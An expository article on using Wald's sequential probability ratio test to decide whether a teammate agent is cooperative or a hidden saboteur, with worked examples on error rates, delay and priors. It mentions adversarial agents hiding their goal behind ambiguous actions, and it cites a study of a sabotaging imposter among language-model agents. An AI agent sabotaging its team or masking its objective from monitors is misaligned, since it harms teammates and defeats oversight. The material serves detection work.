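# Sequential Testing of Whether a Teammate Is Cooperative or Adversarial

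## Telling a teammate's objective from its actions

Sequential testing of a teammate's objective uses actions observed one at a time to decide whether a team member is working for or against the team's reward. It draws its statistical methods from sequential analysis, which Abraham Wald developed for industrial quality control during the Second World War and set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It models behaviour as reinforcement learning does, describing an agent by the reward it pursues.

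In one test setting, several agents move around a small grid collecting boxes, and one of them may want the collection to fail. Each agent has a strength and each box has a weight, and agents can lift a box only if their combined strength is enough. *It Is Among Us* (do Carmo Alves, Varma and colleagues, 2024) uses grids of 5×5 and 9×9 cells with three or five agents, one of them an impostor who tries to keep the number of collected boxes down. *Task-based ad-hoc teamwork with adversary* (Shafipour and Fallah, 2021) describes an earlier version in which heavy items need two or more robots and a single hidden adversary minimises the team's reward.

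Research on ad hoc teamwork, where agents must cooperate with strangers without prior coordination, normally assumes that no teammate is adversarial. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) lists a common objective as one of the field's three key assumptions. Teammates may have private goals, but none that conflict with the shared task. A footballer who dribbles instead of passing to an open teammate may look selfish, but under this assumption the player must be trying to help the team. Without it, the player could also be working against the team, and an observer has to decide which explanation is right.

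An observer watches a teammate, the suspect, and after each action can accuse it, clear it, or keep watching. The team loses a worker if the observer accuses an honest teammate, and a saboteur is free to continue if the observer clears it. Waiting is also risky, because a saboteur does damage while the observer decides.

A single action usually gives too little evidence of a teammate's objective. In *Know Your Enemy*, Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2024) trained classifiers to recognise adversarial agents in deep reinforcement learning. The classifiers were about 71% accurate when given one timestep and about 98% accurate when given the same inputs as a time series. The observer therefore needs to add up evidence across actions, which requires giving each action a numerical score.

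### From a reward to a probability for every action

A state is everything about the grid that affects what can happen next, such as the positions of the agents and the remaining boxes. In each state the suspect picks an action, either taking a step, waiting, or trying to load a box. A numerical reward follows each action, such as 1 whenever the team collects a box. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the total future reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s.

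The suspect pursues the team's reward under the cooperative hypothesis, H0, and an opposing reward under the adversarial hypothesis, H1. In the simplest case, the opposing reward is the team's reward with its sign reversed. Each reward has its own Q-values, Q0 and Q1, so the observer has to solve the planning problem twice.

Q-values are not yet probabilities. A perfect planner would always take the best action, and an observer who expected perfection would have to convict an honest teammate at its first slip. The usual repair is the noisily rational policy:

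π(a | s) = exp(κQ(s,a)) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of exp(κQ(s,a′)) over every action a′ open to the suspect in state s, which makes the probabilities add up to one. κ measures how reliably the suspect picks the better action. At κ = 0 it chooses at random, and as κ grows, the probability of the best action approaches one. (Many papers write β for κ, but β is also the usual symbol for a test's miss rate.) *Human irrationality* (2021), a study of how imperfect planners affect reward inference, calls this the most popular stochastic model in the field.

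*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form from the assumption that an agent's choices earn a satisfactory reward on average without being perfect. The distribution over choices that meets this condition and assumes nothing else is the one with the greatest entropy, and it is exponential. κ rises as the permitted shortfall in reward shrinks.

The same derivation extends to negative κ, which describes an "anti-rational" agent that favours the worst option. In a one-step choice, reversing the sign of κ has the same effect as reversing the sign of the reward. A teammate who reliably does the worst thing out of confusion therefore has the same policy as one who does it on purpose, and an observer cannot distinguish them however many actions they see. The test compares two policies, and any motive is the observer's interpretation of the policy that better fits the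 actions.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used a different noise model to infer the goals of an object moving in a grid world. It gives the object a fixed chance of error, spread equally over all the actions that are not best, so taking a slightly longer route is as likely a mistake as blocking a doorway. The exponential policy makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which suits this problem better because sabotage looks like a serious mistake.

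### What one action is worth

With two policies in hand, a question about motives becomes a question about likelihoods: how probable was this action for an adversary, and how probable for a cooperative teammate? The natural log of the ratio of those two probabilities is the log-likelihood ratio. Writing out both noisily rational policies gives

log [π1(a | s) / π0(a | s)] = κ[Q1(s,a) − Q0(s,a)] − [log Z1(s) − log Z0(s)]

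The Q-value difference measures how much more the action is worth to an adversary than to a cooperator. κ scales this difference because a more reliable agent's choice reveals more about its objective. The log Z difference corrects for the other actions the agent could have taken. It is the same for every action in a given state, and without it the observer would badly misread the evidence.

In a made-up example, the suspect stands next to a box while a teammate approaches along a corridor. The suspect can load the box, wait, or step into the teammate's path. With κ = 2 and a single decision, Q1 = −Q0.

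| Action | Q0 | Q1 | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 1 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | −2 |
| Wait | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | +2 |

Waiting is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it provides no evidence about the suspect's objective. Its Q-value difference times κ is −2, which on its own would count in the suspect's favour. But every action in this state is worth at least as much to a cooperator as to an adversary, and subtracting the log Z difference, also −2, cancels that common advantage. An adversary that knows it is being observed can use goal-ambiguous actions like waiting to hide its objective.

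The observer adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the actions it sees. Two blocks and a load, for example, total +2 nats. The observer should then multiply its prior odds that the suspect is adversarial by the exponential of this total. Mirsky and colleagues report that this kind of Bayesian updating is already the dominant way to identify a teammate's "type", which here means its policy.

An action's probability matters both for an impostor and for an honest teammate. Do Carmo Alves and colleagues use a rougher conversion, in which an impostor's probability of taking an action is one minus that action's share of the total Q-value. Two actions worth 0.32 and 0.89 to the team thus get probabilities of about 0.74 and 0.26. The update multiplies each teammate's suspicion by this probability and rescales across the team. This is quick and needs no κ, but because the update doesn't divide by the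 chance that an honest teammate would have done the same, an action that honest teammates often take can still raise suspicion.

How fast does the evidence build up? The evidence rate is the average log-likelihood ratio per action when the suspect really is adversarial, and it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies:

D(s) = Σ π1(a | s) log [π1(a | s) / π0(a | s)], summed over the actions a

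In the corridor the rate is 1.15 nats per action. If the suspect is cooperative, the sum instead falls by an average of 1.15 nats per action; the two rates match only because the example is symmetric. At κ = 0.5 the rate drops to 0.08, so a suspect that is a quarter as reliable takes about fourteen times as many actions to read. Over a longer game the suspect passes through many states, some revealing and some not. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) therefore averages the divergence over states, weighting each by how often an agent following the alternative policy visits it. The paper's detector multiplies the same per-action likelihood ratios.

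### Errors, delay and the trouble with looking twice

The false accusation rate, α, is the probability that the observer accuses a cooperative teammate, and the miss rate, β, is the probability that it clears an adversarial one. The chance that an accused teammate is innocent depends on both rates and on how common adversaries are. The detection delay is the number of actions the observer sees before it accuses an adversarial teammate.

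The simplest plan, deciding after a fixed number of actions, say twenty, can take longer than necessary or end with no evidence. In the corridor example, an adversary has about a one-in-five chance of blocking on all of its first four moves. The sum is then +8, a factor of nearly 3,000 in favour of the teammate being adversarial, but the observer must still watch sixteen more actions. If a teammate instead waits for all twenty actions, the sum is zero and the observer must decide without evidence.

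Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) adds up log-likelihood ratios until the sum crosses an upper threshold for accusing the teammate or a lower one for clearing it, so the number of observations is not fixed in advance. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Their theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is only approximately true of a teammate moving from state to state, but fixing the number of observations is wasteful either way.

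A tempting shortcut is to keep an ordinary significance test and run it again after every action, accusing as soon as the result falls below 5%. This breaks the 5% promise, which covers one look at a sample whose size the tester chose beforehand. Each further look gives an innocent suspect another chance to seem guilty. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount the figures McPherson gave to doctors running clinical trials: ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and restoring 5% would take a threshold of 1.07% at each look. (Ten independent tests would give 40%. Successive looks share most of their data, so the damage is smaller.)

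The false-positive rate rises with more looks at the data. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated surveys in which the effect under test was exactly zero and ran a conventional 5% test after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. By the end, about 35% of the simulations had produced a false positive. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the error rate approaches 100% as the monitoring period grows without limit. Gauthier and colleagues say that reapplying a static test as the record of play grows is akin to p-hacking.

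In the corridor, the shortcut goes wrong because a cooperative suspect's sum drifts downward, and the threshold of an ordinary test, which checks only whether the record is unusual for a cooperator, drifts down too. Suppose that after twenty actions the suspect has loaded ten times, blocked five times and waited five times. A cooperator does that badly or worse only about 3% of the time, so the ordinary test accuses the suspect. Yet the sum is −10, which means the record is some 22,000 times likelier under cooperation than under sabotage. The SPRT's upper threshold stays fixed, so a cooperative suspect's sum drifts away from it.

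Anytime-valid tests maintain their false accusation rate however often the observer checks the results and whenever it stops. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) brought the idea to online experiments, where users watch results continuously and want to act on them. In simulations by Molitor and colleagues, the anytime-valid version kept the false positive rate below 5%, and in settings typical of published surveys it often saved more than a quarter of the planned sample. Anytime-valid intervals can, however, miss effects that conventional ones detect. On a real survey of 18,021 people, conventional intervals separated 24 of 27 effects from zero, while anytime-valid intervals separated 20.

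### What the observer takes for granted

The basic theory assumes that the teammate's objective stays the same and that the observer knows both policies and sees every action and state correctly. Detecting an objective that changes partway through is a different statistical problem and requires other tools. Orseau and colleagues, for example, use a prior that allows the goal to switch at step t with probability 1/(t + 1).

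The assumption that the observer knows both policies is by far the boldest of these. It requires knowing the adversary's objective, which real adversaries do not announce. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) replaces the single adversarial reward with a continuum of possible ones. The observer must also know κ. Suppose the observer assumes κ = 2 in the corridor, but the suspect is honest and clumsy, with a κ of 0.5. The observer expects a cooperator to block 9% of the time, but this one blocks 25% of the time. The observer therefore puts the chance of a cooperator blocking twice in a row below 1%, when this one does so more than 6% of the time. Two such blocks multiply the odds of guilt by 55. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating κ is particularly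 harmful when inferring rewards from behaviour.

Even with the right κ, the wrong kind of model may still fail. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, object that noisy rationality leaves out the difficulty of planning. One of their agents uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer to a gem, without seeing that it needed to collect two more keys first. Unlike a random slip, a bad plan can produce a whole run of poor actions, which the test would count as separate pieces of evidence against an honest teammate. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes more generally that if the noisily rational model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, running the model backwards cannot recover the correct reward.

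The assumption of full observation is easier to relax, at least in theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give every state a probability of being observed as some other state, and sum over what might have happened. An observer who does the same can still compute a likelihood under each hypothesis, although noisy observations generally provide less evidence per action.

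## How many actions the test needs

An observer that knows both policies can estimate, before the suspect acts, how many actions the test will need. The error rates determine how much evidence the test must collect, and the two policies determine how much evidence an action supplies on average. The number of actions is approximately the first amount divided by the second.

### The two thresholds

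Let S be the running sum of log-likelihood ratios in Wald's test, starting from zero. After each action the observer

- accuses the suspect if S ≥ log((1−β)/α),
- clears the suspect if S ≤ log(β/(1−α)),
- watches another action if S lies between the two.

If the observer accepts a false accusation rate of 1% (α = 0.01) and a miss rate of 5% (β = 0.05), the upper threshold is log 95, or 4.55 nats, and the lower one is −2.99. Accusing takes more evidence than clearing because this observer tolerates fewer false accusations than misses.

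The thresholds limit the test's error rates. The test accuses a teammate only when the sum reaches log 95, so every record of play that ends in an accusation is at least 95 times as probable under H1 as under H0. The test therefore accuses an adversary at least 95 times as often as it accuses a cooperative teammate. Since it can accuse an adversary at most 100% of the time, it accuses a cooperative teammate at most 1/95 of the time, or about 1.05%. The same argument at the lower threshold caps the miss rate at 5.05%.

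Those caps are slightly above the 1% and 5% that the observer asked for. Wald's formulas assume that the sum lands exactly on a threshold, but it usually jumps past. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that one of the two error rates can then exceed its target, although their total never exceeds α + β. An observer that needs a firm guarantee for each rate can use log(1/α) and log β as the thresholds instead. Here those are 4.61 and −3.00, which are at most about a twentieth of a nat farther from zero than Wald's.

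### Why no other test is faster on average

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that among tests with the same error rates, the SPRT needs the fewest actions on average, whether the teammate is adversarial or cooperative. Even a test that takes longer over cooperative teammates can't catch adversaries sooner on average at those error rates. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, calls this result unexpectedly strong.

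The proof first solves a different problem, in which each action of delay carries a penalty, each kind of mistake carries a larger one, and the suspect has some prior probability of being adversarial. At any point, the observer's best decision depends only on the updated probability, regardless of how many actions it has seen. The observer therefore minimizes the expected total penalty by accusing the suspect above one fixed probability, clearing it below another and continuing to watch in between. With a fixed prior, those two probabilities correspond to two fixed values of the sum, so this rule is an SPRT. A rival rule with no more errors and a shorter average delay would have a lower expected penalty, which is a contradiction.

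The theorem requires the actions to be independent draws from one distribution and both hypotheses to be fully specified. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, add that the thresholds must produce exactly the error rates in question. They also report a 1981 result by Lai that the test is still approximately optimal for many kinds of dependent observations, such as a suspect's actions in changing states.

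*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates how much time the SPRT saves compared with a fixed-length test when evidence arrives as a continuous noisy stream. When the two error rates are equal, the average saving is always between 36% and 75%, and it grows as the test gets stricter. It is 51% at error rates of 5% and 58% at 1%. The 75% is only a limit, and even a 70% saving requires error rates of about two in ten million.

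Their formulas also cover unequal error rates. At α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the SPRT uses 47% fewer observations than the fixed test when the suspect is adversarial and 63% fewer when it is cooperative. But Doerks and colleagues show that when both error rates are tiny but very unequal, the saving can almost vanish under whichever hypothesis takes longer to settle.

### From evidence to actions

Let N be the number of actions the observer has seen when the test stops, and let D be the evidence rate. Wald's identity relates them to the expected value of the sum at that moment:

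E[S at stopping] = E[N] × D

This would be obvious if N were fixed in advance. It also holds when the observer chooses when to stop, because the observer decides whether to watch each action before seeing it. Before the observer sees an action, its expected contribution to the sum is therefore D, whether or not it turns out to be the last. The actions in a finished test are still not a fair sample of the suspect's behaviour. For example, the last action before an accusation always points towards guilt.

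If the sum stops exactly on a threshold, its expected value is easy to find. An adversary's sum ends at 4.55 with probability 0.95 and at −2.99 with probability 0.05, which averages to 4.18 nats. In symbols, the expected number of actions for an adversarial suspect is

E[N] ≈ [(1−β) log((1−β)/α) + β log(β/(1−α))] / D

For a cooperative suspect, the sum ends at −2.99 with probability 0.99 and at 4.55 with probability 0.01, an average of −2.91 nats. The expected number of actions is 2.91 divided by the average amount the sum falls per action. That amount is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the other direction, from the cooperative policy to the adversarial one.

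In the corridor example, where the suspect could load, wait or block, the evidence rate was 1.15 nats per action at κ = 2, so the test should need about 3.6 actions to expose an adversary. At κ = 0.5, the rate was only 0.08 nats per action, so it should need about 51.

### Why 4.18 nats is also a minimum

The SPRT collects 4.18 nats on average from an adversary, and any other test with these error rates must collect at least as much.

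For any test, the average log-likelihood ratio over the cases in which it accuses an adversary is at least log((1−β)/α), the logarithm of how many times more often the test accuses adversaries than cooperators. This follows from applying Jensen's inequality to the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio, because the average of the logarithms of several numbers is never more than the logarithm of the numbers' average. Over the cases in which the test clears an adversary, the average is at least log(β/(1−α)). Weighting the two bounds by how often each case happens gives 0.95 × 4.55 − 0.05 × 2.99 = 4.18 again. By Wald's identity, the expected number of actions is then at least 4.18/D.

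*A Lower Bound for the Average Sample Number of a Sequential Test* (Hoeffding, 1953) derived an early limit of this type for arbitrary sequential tests. *DP-SPRT* (2025), a paper on tests that protect the privacy of the data, obtains the 4.18-nat form from the data-processing inequality. By this inequality, reducing the record of play to a verdict cannot add information, so the full record must separate the hypotheses at least as well as the verdict does. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) applies the inequality to tests that never miss an adversary (β = 0), for which the requirement is log(1/α), or 4.61 nats when α is 1%.

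The limit is the same whether a neural network or a person reads the suspect's actions. A better classifier can bring a poor test closer to 4.18/D, but going lower requires a larger D, which the observer might get from situations where the two policies differ more. The limit is on the average number of actions, so a single test can finish with far fewer.

### An open saboteur and a mild one

Suppose the suspect chooses between a helpful action and a harmful one at every step. A cooperative teammate takes the helpful action with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the harmful one by mistake. A fully opposed teammate helps with probability 0.2. A harmful action is then four times as likely under H1, so it adds log 4, or 1.39 nats, of evidence for H1, and a helpful action subtracts the same amount. The evidence rate is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 nats per action.

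A mild saboteur, by contrast, helps with probability 0.6 and does harm twice as often as a cooperative teammate. The table gives Wald's approximation for both cases, with the same 1% and 5% error rates.

| | Fully opposed | Mild saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of helping under H1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Log-likelihood ratio of a harmful action | +1.39 | +0.69 |
| Log-likelihood ratio of a helpful action | −1.39 | −0.29 |
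| Evidence rate, adversarial suspect | 0.83 | 0.105 |
| Expected actions, adversarial suspect | 5.0 | 40 |
| Rate of fall, cooperative suspect | 0.83 | 0.092 |
| Expected actions, cooperative suspect | 3.5 | 32 |

The mild saboteur takes eight times as many actions to detect as the fully opposed one because most of its actions look honest. Each harmful action provides only half as much evidence as in the fully opposed case, and two or three helpful actions cancel it out. A fixed-length test would need about 75 actions to reach the same error rates.

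An observer also needs more actions to clear an honest teammate when it is testing for mild sabotage. It needs about 32, compared with about four when it is testing only for full opposition.

Mild sabotage also does more total damage before the test reaches a verdict. Over 40 actions, a mild saboteur does harm about 16 times, roughly eight more than an honest teammate would by mistake. Even with the exact count of 6.5 actions worked out below, a fully opposed teammate does harm about five times, roughly four more than an honest one would.

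### Overshoot

Wald's approximation gives five actions for the fully opposed case. That case is simple enough to solve exactly, and the exact answer is about 6.5 actions.

Every action moves the sum up or down by 1.39. An accusation requires a sum of at least 4.55. Three more harmful actions than helpful ones give only 4.16, so the observer needs a lead of four, which gives 5.55. To clear the suspect, the sum must fall to −2.99 or lower. Two more helpful actions than harmful ones give −2.77, so this takes a lead of three. The test is therefore a random walk in the number of harmful actions minus helpful ones, starting at 0 and ending at +4 or −3.

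The walk always stops exactly at one of those two points, so the inequalities that limited the errors become equations. The MIT notes solve them for any walk of this type. A record that ends at +4 is 4⁴ = 256 times as likely under H1, and one that ends at −3 is 4³ = 64 times as likely under H0. With α′ and β′ for the error rates that the test really has,

1 − β′ = 256α′ and 1 − α′ = 64β′

These give α′ = 63/16,383, or 0.38%, and β′ = 255/16,383, or 1.6%. An adversary's walk ends on average at 4 × 0.984 − 3 × 0.016 = 3.89. Each of the adversary's actions moves the walk up by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the test takes an average of 3.89/0.6, or about 6.5 actions. The same calculation gives 5.0 actions for a cooperative suspect, compared with 3.5 from Wald's approximation.

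The extra actions come from overshoot, the amount by which the sum passes a threshold when the test stops. At an accusation the sum is 5.55, one nat more than the test needed. The overshoot also lowers the error rates to 0.38% and 1.6%, both less than half of what the observer asked for. The minimum for those rates is 5.39 nats, which is exactly what this test collects. The observer cannot save time by accusing at a lead of three, because the test would then accuse 1.5% of cooperative teammates.

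A fixed-length test of this suspect needs ten actions, with an accusation if six or more are harmful. Its error rates are 0.64% for accusing a cooperative teammate and 3.3% for missing an adversary, both higher than the walk's. It also takes 50% longer on average to reach a decision about an adversary.

The number of actions varies widely around the average of 6.5. About 41% of fully opposed suspects do harm four times in a row and are accused after the fourth action, the earliest possible point, while about 9% are still under observation after ten. A suspect that fits neither hypothesis can take even longer to judge. If it helps exactly half the time, the walk has no drift and lasts 12 actions on average. The optimality theorem does not cover such suspects. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe separate research on the Kiefer-Weiss problem, which is to find tests that are quick when the truth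 lies between the hypotheses.

Overshoot matters most when one action can cover a large part of the distance to a threshold. In the corridor, each informative action is worth two nats, and overshoot raises the expected delay from 3.6 actions to 5.1. With the mild saboteur, no action adds more than 0.69 nats, so overshoot at the upper threshold can't exceed that amount. This is less than seven actions' worth of evidence, on top of the 40 actions' worth needed to reach the threshold.

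*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) measured the same effect with rates from a real marketing experiment. Of the customers e-mailed about men's merchandise, 1.25% bought something, compared with 0.57% of a control group, and the e-mailed customers also visited the site more often. An SPRT for either difference needed 2% to 14% more customers than the theoretical minimum, mostly because its error rates were lower than their targets. It was within 1% of the minimum for the error rates it actually had. The false positive rate was about a fifth below its target, while the miss rate was almost exactly on target. That fits the step sizes, since a purchase raises the sum a lot and each customer who buys nothing lowers it only slightly.

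In 1970, Gary Lorden proved a general bound on how far a test is expected to overshoot its threshold. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, the expected overshoot is at most the average squared upward step (counting downward steps as zero) divided by the average step. In the fully opposed case, this bound is 1.85 nats, while the true overshoot at an accusation is 0.99. The overshoot also can't exceed the largest single step, which gives a tighter bound of 1.39. Lorden's bound is more useful when an occasional action carries a very large amount of evidence and there is no convenient largest step.

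Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the loss. They cap the product of the likelihood ratios, whose logarithm is the sum S, at 1/α, since any excess is wasted. The cap leaves some room in the false accusation rate. They use that room to multiply each new likelihood ratio by a factor of at least one, as large as the guarantee allows. The boosted test never stops later than the version with guaranteed thresholds. In their simulations, it also needed fewer observations than the test with Wald's approximate thresholds.

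### Small differences in value

The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 were assumed. If the policies are noisily rational, the probabilities are determined by the values of the actions, so we can work out how the delay depends on what is at stake in each choice.

Suppose again that there are two actions and that the two hypotheses have opposite preferences. Let x be the log-odds that a cooperative teammate takes the helpful action. Under the noisily rational policy,

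x = κ × [Q0(helpful) − Q0(harmful)]

so x is the gap in value between the actions multiplied by the suspect's reliability. A cooperative teammate helps with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and an adversary does harm with the same probability. Each harmful action adds x to the sum, and each helpful one subtracts x. The evidence rate for an adversary is therefore

D = px − (1 − p)x = x(2p − 1) = x·tanh(x/2)

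The last step holds because 2p − 1 equals tanh(x/2), which rises from 0 towards 1. When p is 0.8, x is log 4 and tanh(x/2) is 0.6, so their product is 0.83 nats, as before.

For small x, tanh(x/2) is about x/2, so the rate is about x²/2. The rate depends on the square because, when the value gap is small, each action moves the sum less, and the adversary takes the harmful action only slightly more often than the helpful one, so most of the movement cancels. Halving a small gap therefore roughly quadruples the delay. In Doerks and colleagues' continuous model, the average number of observations is likewise proportional to the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio.

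This table shows the delay for an adversarial suspect as x doubles, still with error rates of 1% and 5%. The last column gives the exact solution for the random walk.

| x | Probability that a cooperator helps | Evidence rate | Actions, Wald's approximation | Actions, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.020 | 210 | 212 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.079 | 53 | 57 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 14 | 15 |
| 1.6 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
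| 3.2 | 0.96 | 2.95 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The fourfold rule holds well in the upper rows but fails at the bottom. When x is large, an adversary almost always takes the harmful action, so the rate is close to x and doubling x can at most halve the delay. The actual reduction is smaller because actions come in whole numbers. At x = 3.2, one harmful action is not enough for an accusation, so the observer always needs at least two.

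The exact delay also changes in jumps as x varies, because the required lead must be a whole number of actions. At x = 1.6, the test needs a lead of three harmful actions and takes 4.2 actions on average. At x = 1.39, the earlier example, it needs a lead of four and takes 6.5. A cooperative teammate helps 83% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, a difference an observer would struggle to notice.

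## False accusation against delay

The test described so far uses two given error rates. To choose them, the observer needs to know how rare adversaries are, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how much harm an adversary does while the observer waits.

### How many of the accused are innocent

Suppose an observer tests 10,000 teammates, of whom 100 (1%) are adversarial, at α = 0.01 and β = 0.05. It accuses 95 of the adversaries and 99 (1%) of the 9,900 honest teammates. About half of the accused (51%) are therefore honest, even though the test rarely accuses any given honest teammate.

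The problem is milder when the thing being detected is common. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, apply the same formula to online experiments in which 30% of the tested changes have a real effect. With a 5% false positive rate and an 85% chance of detecting a real effect, about 12% of the discoveries are false.

For 95% of accusations to be right, the observer can accuse only one honest teammate for every 19 adversaries. That allows five false accusations among 9,900 honest teammates, so α must fall to about 0.0005. This raises the upper threshold from 4.55 to 7.54 nats. The mild saboteur, which does harm 40% of the time, compared with 20% for an honest teammate, then takes about 67 actions to detect instead of 40. The lower threshold barely moves, so clearing an honest teammate takes about 33 actions instead of 32.

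This table uses Wald's approximation, with β = 0.05 and 1% of teammates adversarial.

| α | Share of the accused who are innocent | Actions, mild saboteur | Actions, fully opposed suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51% | 40 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 9% | 61 | 7.7 |
| 0.0005 | 5% | 67 | 8.4 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 82 | 10.3 |

Delay grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Each tenfold cut in α reduces the number of honest teammates accused tenfold and raises the threshold by 2.3 nats, which adds about 21 actions to the time needed to detect the mild saboteur.

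The first cuts in α therefore prevent many more false accusations per extra harmful action than the later ones. Suppose all 100 adversaries are mild saboteurs. Lowering α from 0.01 to 0.0005 spares 94 honest teammates. During the 27 extra actions this requires, each saboteur does about five more harmful things than an honest teammate would, or about 540 in all, which is roughly six for each teammate spared. Lowering α further to 0.0001 spares only four more teammates, with more than 70 additional harmful actions for each.

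### The same sum with a different starting point

A Bayesian observer reaches the same threshold by another route. It multiplies its prior odds, the odds that a teammate is adversarial before anyone has seen it act, by the likelihood ratio to get posterior odds. In logarithms this is simple addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + S

where S is the test's running sum. If 1% of teammates are adversarial, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the total starts at −4.60 instead of zero. A posterior of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or +2.94. The distance between them is 7.54 nats, exactly the threshold that the count of accused teammates gave.

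The same arithmetic explains why 4.55 nats of evidence was too little. Adding it to the prior log-odds of −4.60 leaves the odds that the teammate is adversarial just short of even. If half of all teammates had been adversarial, the same evidence would have made the observer 99% sure that this one was.

### Pricing mistakes and waiting

Asking for 95% is still arbitrary. A better choice follows from putting figures on the three penalties in the SPRT's optimality proof: A for accusing an honest teammate, C for clearing an adversary, and c for each action spent waiting. Let p be the current probability that the suspect is adversarial, and let V(p) be the expected future cost if the observer makes the best choices from now on. Then

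V(p) = min{ (1 − p)A, pC, c + E[V(p′)] }

The three terms are the losses from accusing now, clearing now, and watching one more action, after which the probability becomes p′. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* sets up the problem in the same way for a Navy captain who suspected that a wartime trial of two projectiles would waste ammunition. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick solved problems of this kind in 1949 by working backwards, according to QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem*.

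The optimality proof relied on the best rule being a pair of thresholds on p. The argument for this starts from the fact that any fixed plan for watching and deciding has one expected loss if the suspect is honest and another if it is adversarial. The plan's overall expected loss is the average of the two weighted by p, which is a straight line in p. At each p, the best plan is the one whose line is lowest, so the lowest achievable expected loss is a curve in p that never bends upwards.

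Suppose clearing is the best choice at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.03. Between those points, the curve of lowest expected loss cannot dip below the straight line joining them, which is the expected loss from clearing. It cannot rise above that line either, because clearing is always available. Clearing is therefore also best at p = 0.02. The same argument applies to accusing, so watching is best only in a single band of probabilities between the two. *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1950) proves the underlying property in a more general form that allows infinitely many possible decisions.

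When the suspect is fully opposed, each of its actions multiplies or divides the odds by four. Suppose the loss is 1 for each action the observer waits, 300 for a false accusation and 100 for clearing an adversary. Starting from even odds, the rule with the lowest expected loss accuses when harmful actions lead by four and clears when helpful actions lead by three, the same leads that error rates of 1% and 5% produced earlier. These leads remain best for any false-accusation loss between about 150 and 580, so the observer needs only a rough estimate of that loss. If the loss from waiting is 4 per action instead of 1, the best leads fall to three and two.

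The prior can matter more than any of this. If only one teammate in 65 is adversarial, the odds start at 1 to 64, the same odds an observer would reach after seeing three helpful actions from an even start. With the original losses, the observer should clear the teammate without watching it, because clearing has an expected loss of 100/65, or about 1.5, while watching one action and then making the best decision has an expected loss of about 2.0. An observer with fixed error rates would still test every teammate.

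That calculation assigns the same penalty to watching an honest teammate as to watching a saboteur, which makes sense if delay mainly uses up the observer's time. If the harm from delay is sabotage, only adversaries cause it. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) uses a model that lets the penalty for waiting depend on the hidden truth in this way. The expected penalty for each action is then p times the harm, which is still linear in p, so the two thresholds remain. But when suspicion is faint, watching longer does little expected harm, so the observer should be slower to clear the teammate.

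A deadline also changes the thresholds, because a saboteur cleared near the end of a game has little time left to do damage and the observer has fewer chances to learn. Schultzberg and Frånberg show that the best rule still has two thresholds, but they may change from one observation to the next. In an example with ten observation periods, the upper threshold stays roughly level for six periods and then declines.

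### What an accusation triggers

The harm from a false accusation depends on what happens to the accused. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, compared several responses in teams of four language-model agents that played chess against an engine by voting on moves. They ran 20 games per condition and scored the final position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

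| Condition | Median final score |
|---|---|
| No imposter | +198 |
| No imposter, but every agent warned that there may be one | +46.5 |
| Imposter, no defence | −284.5 |
| Imposter, detector's scores shown to the team | +30.5 |
| Imposter, flagged agent silently expelled | +262 |

The warning alone left the team a pawn and a half worse off. Agents accused honest teammates, and some concluded that they themselves were the imposter. Public suspicion can therefore harm a team even if nobody is removed from it, and an observer should account for that harm when deciding whether to announce its doubts.

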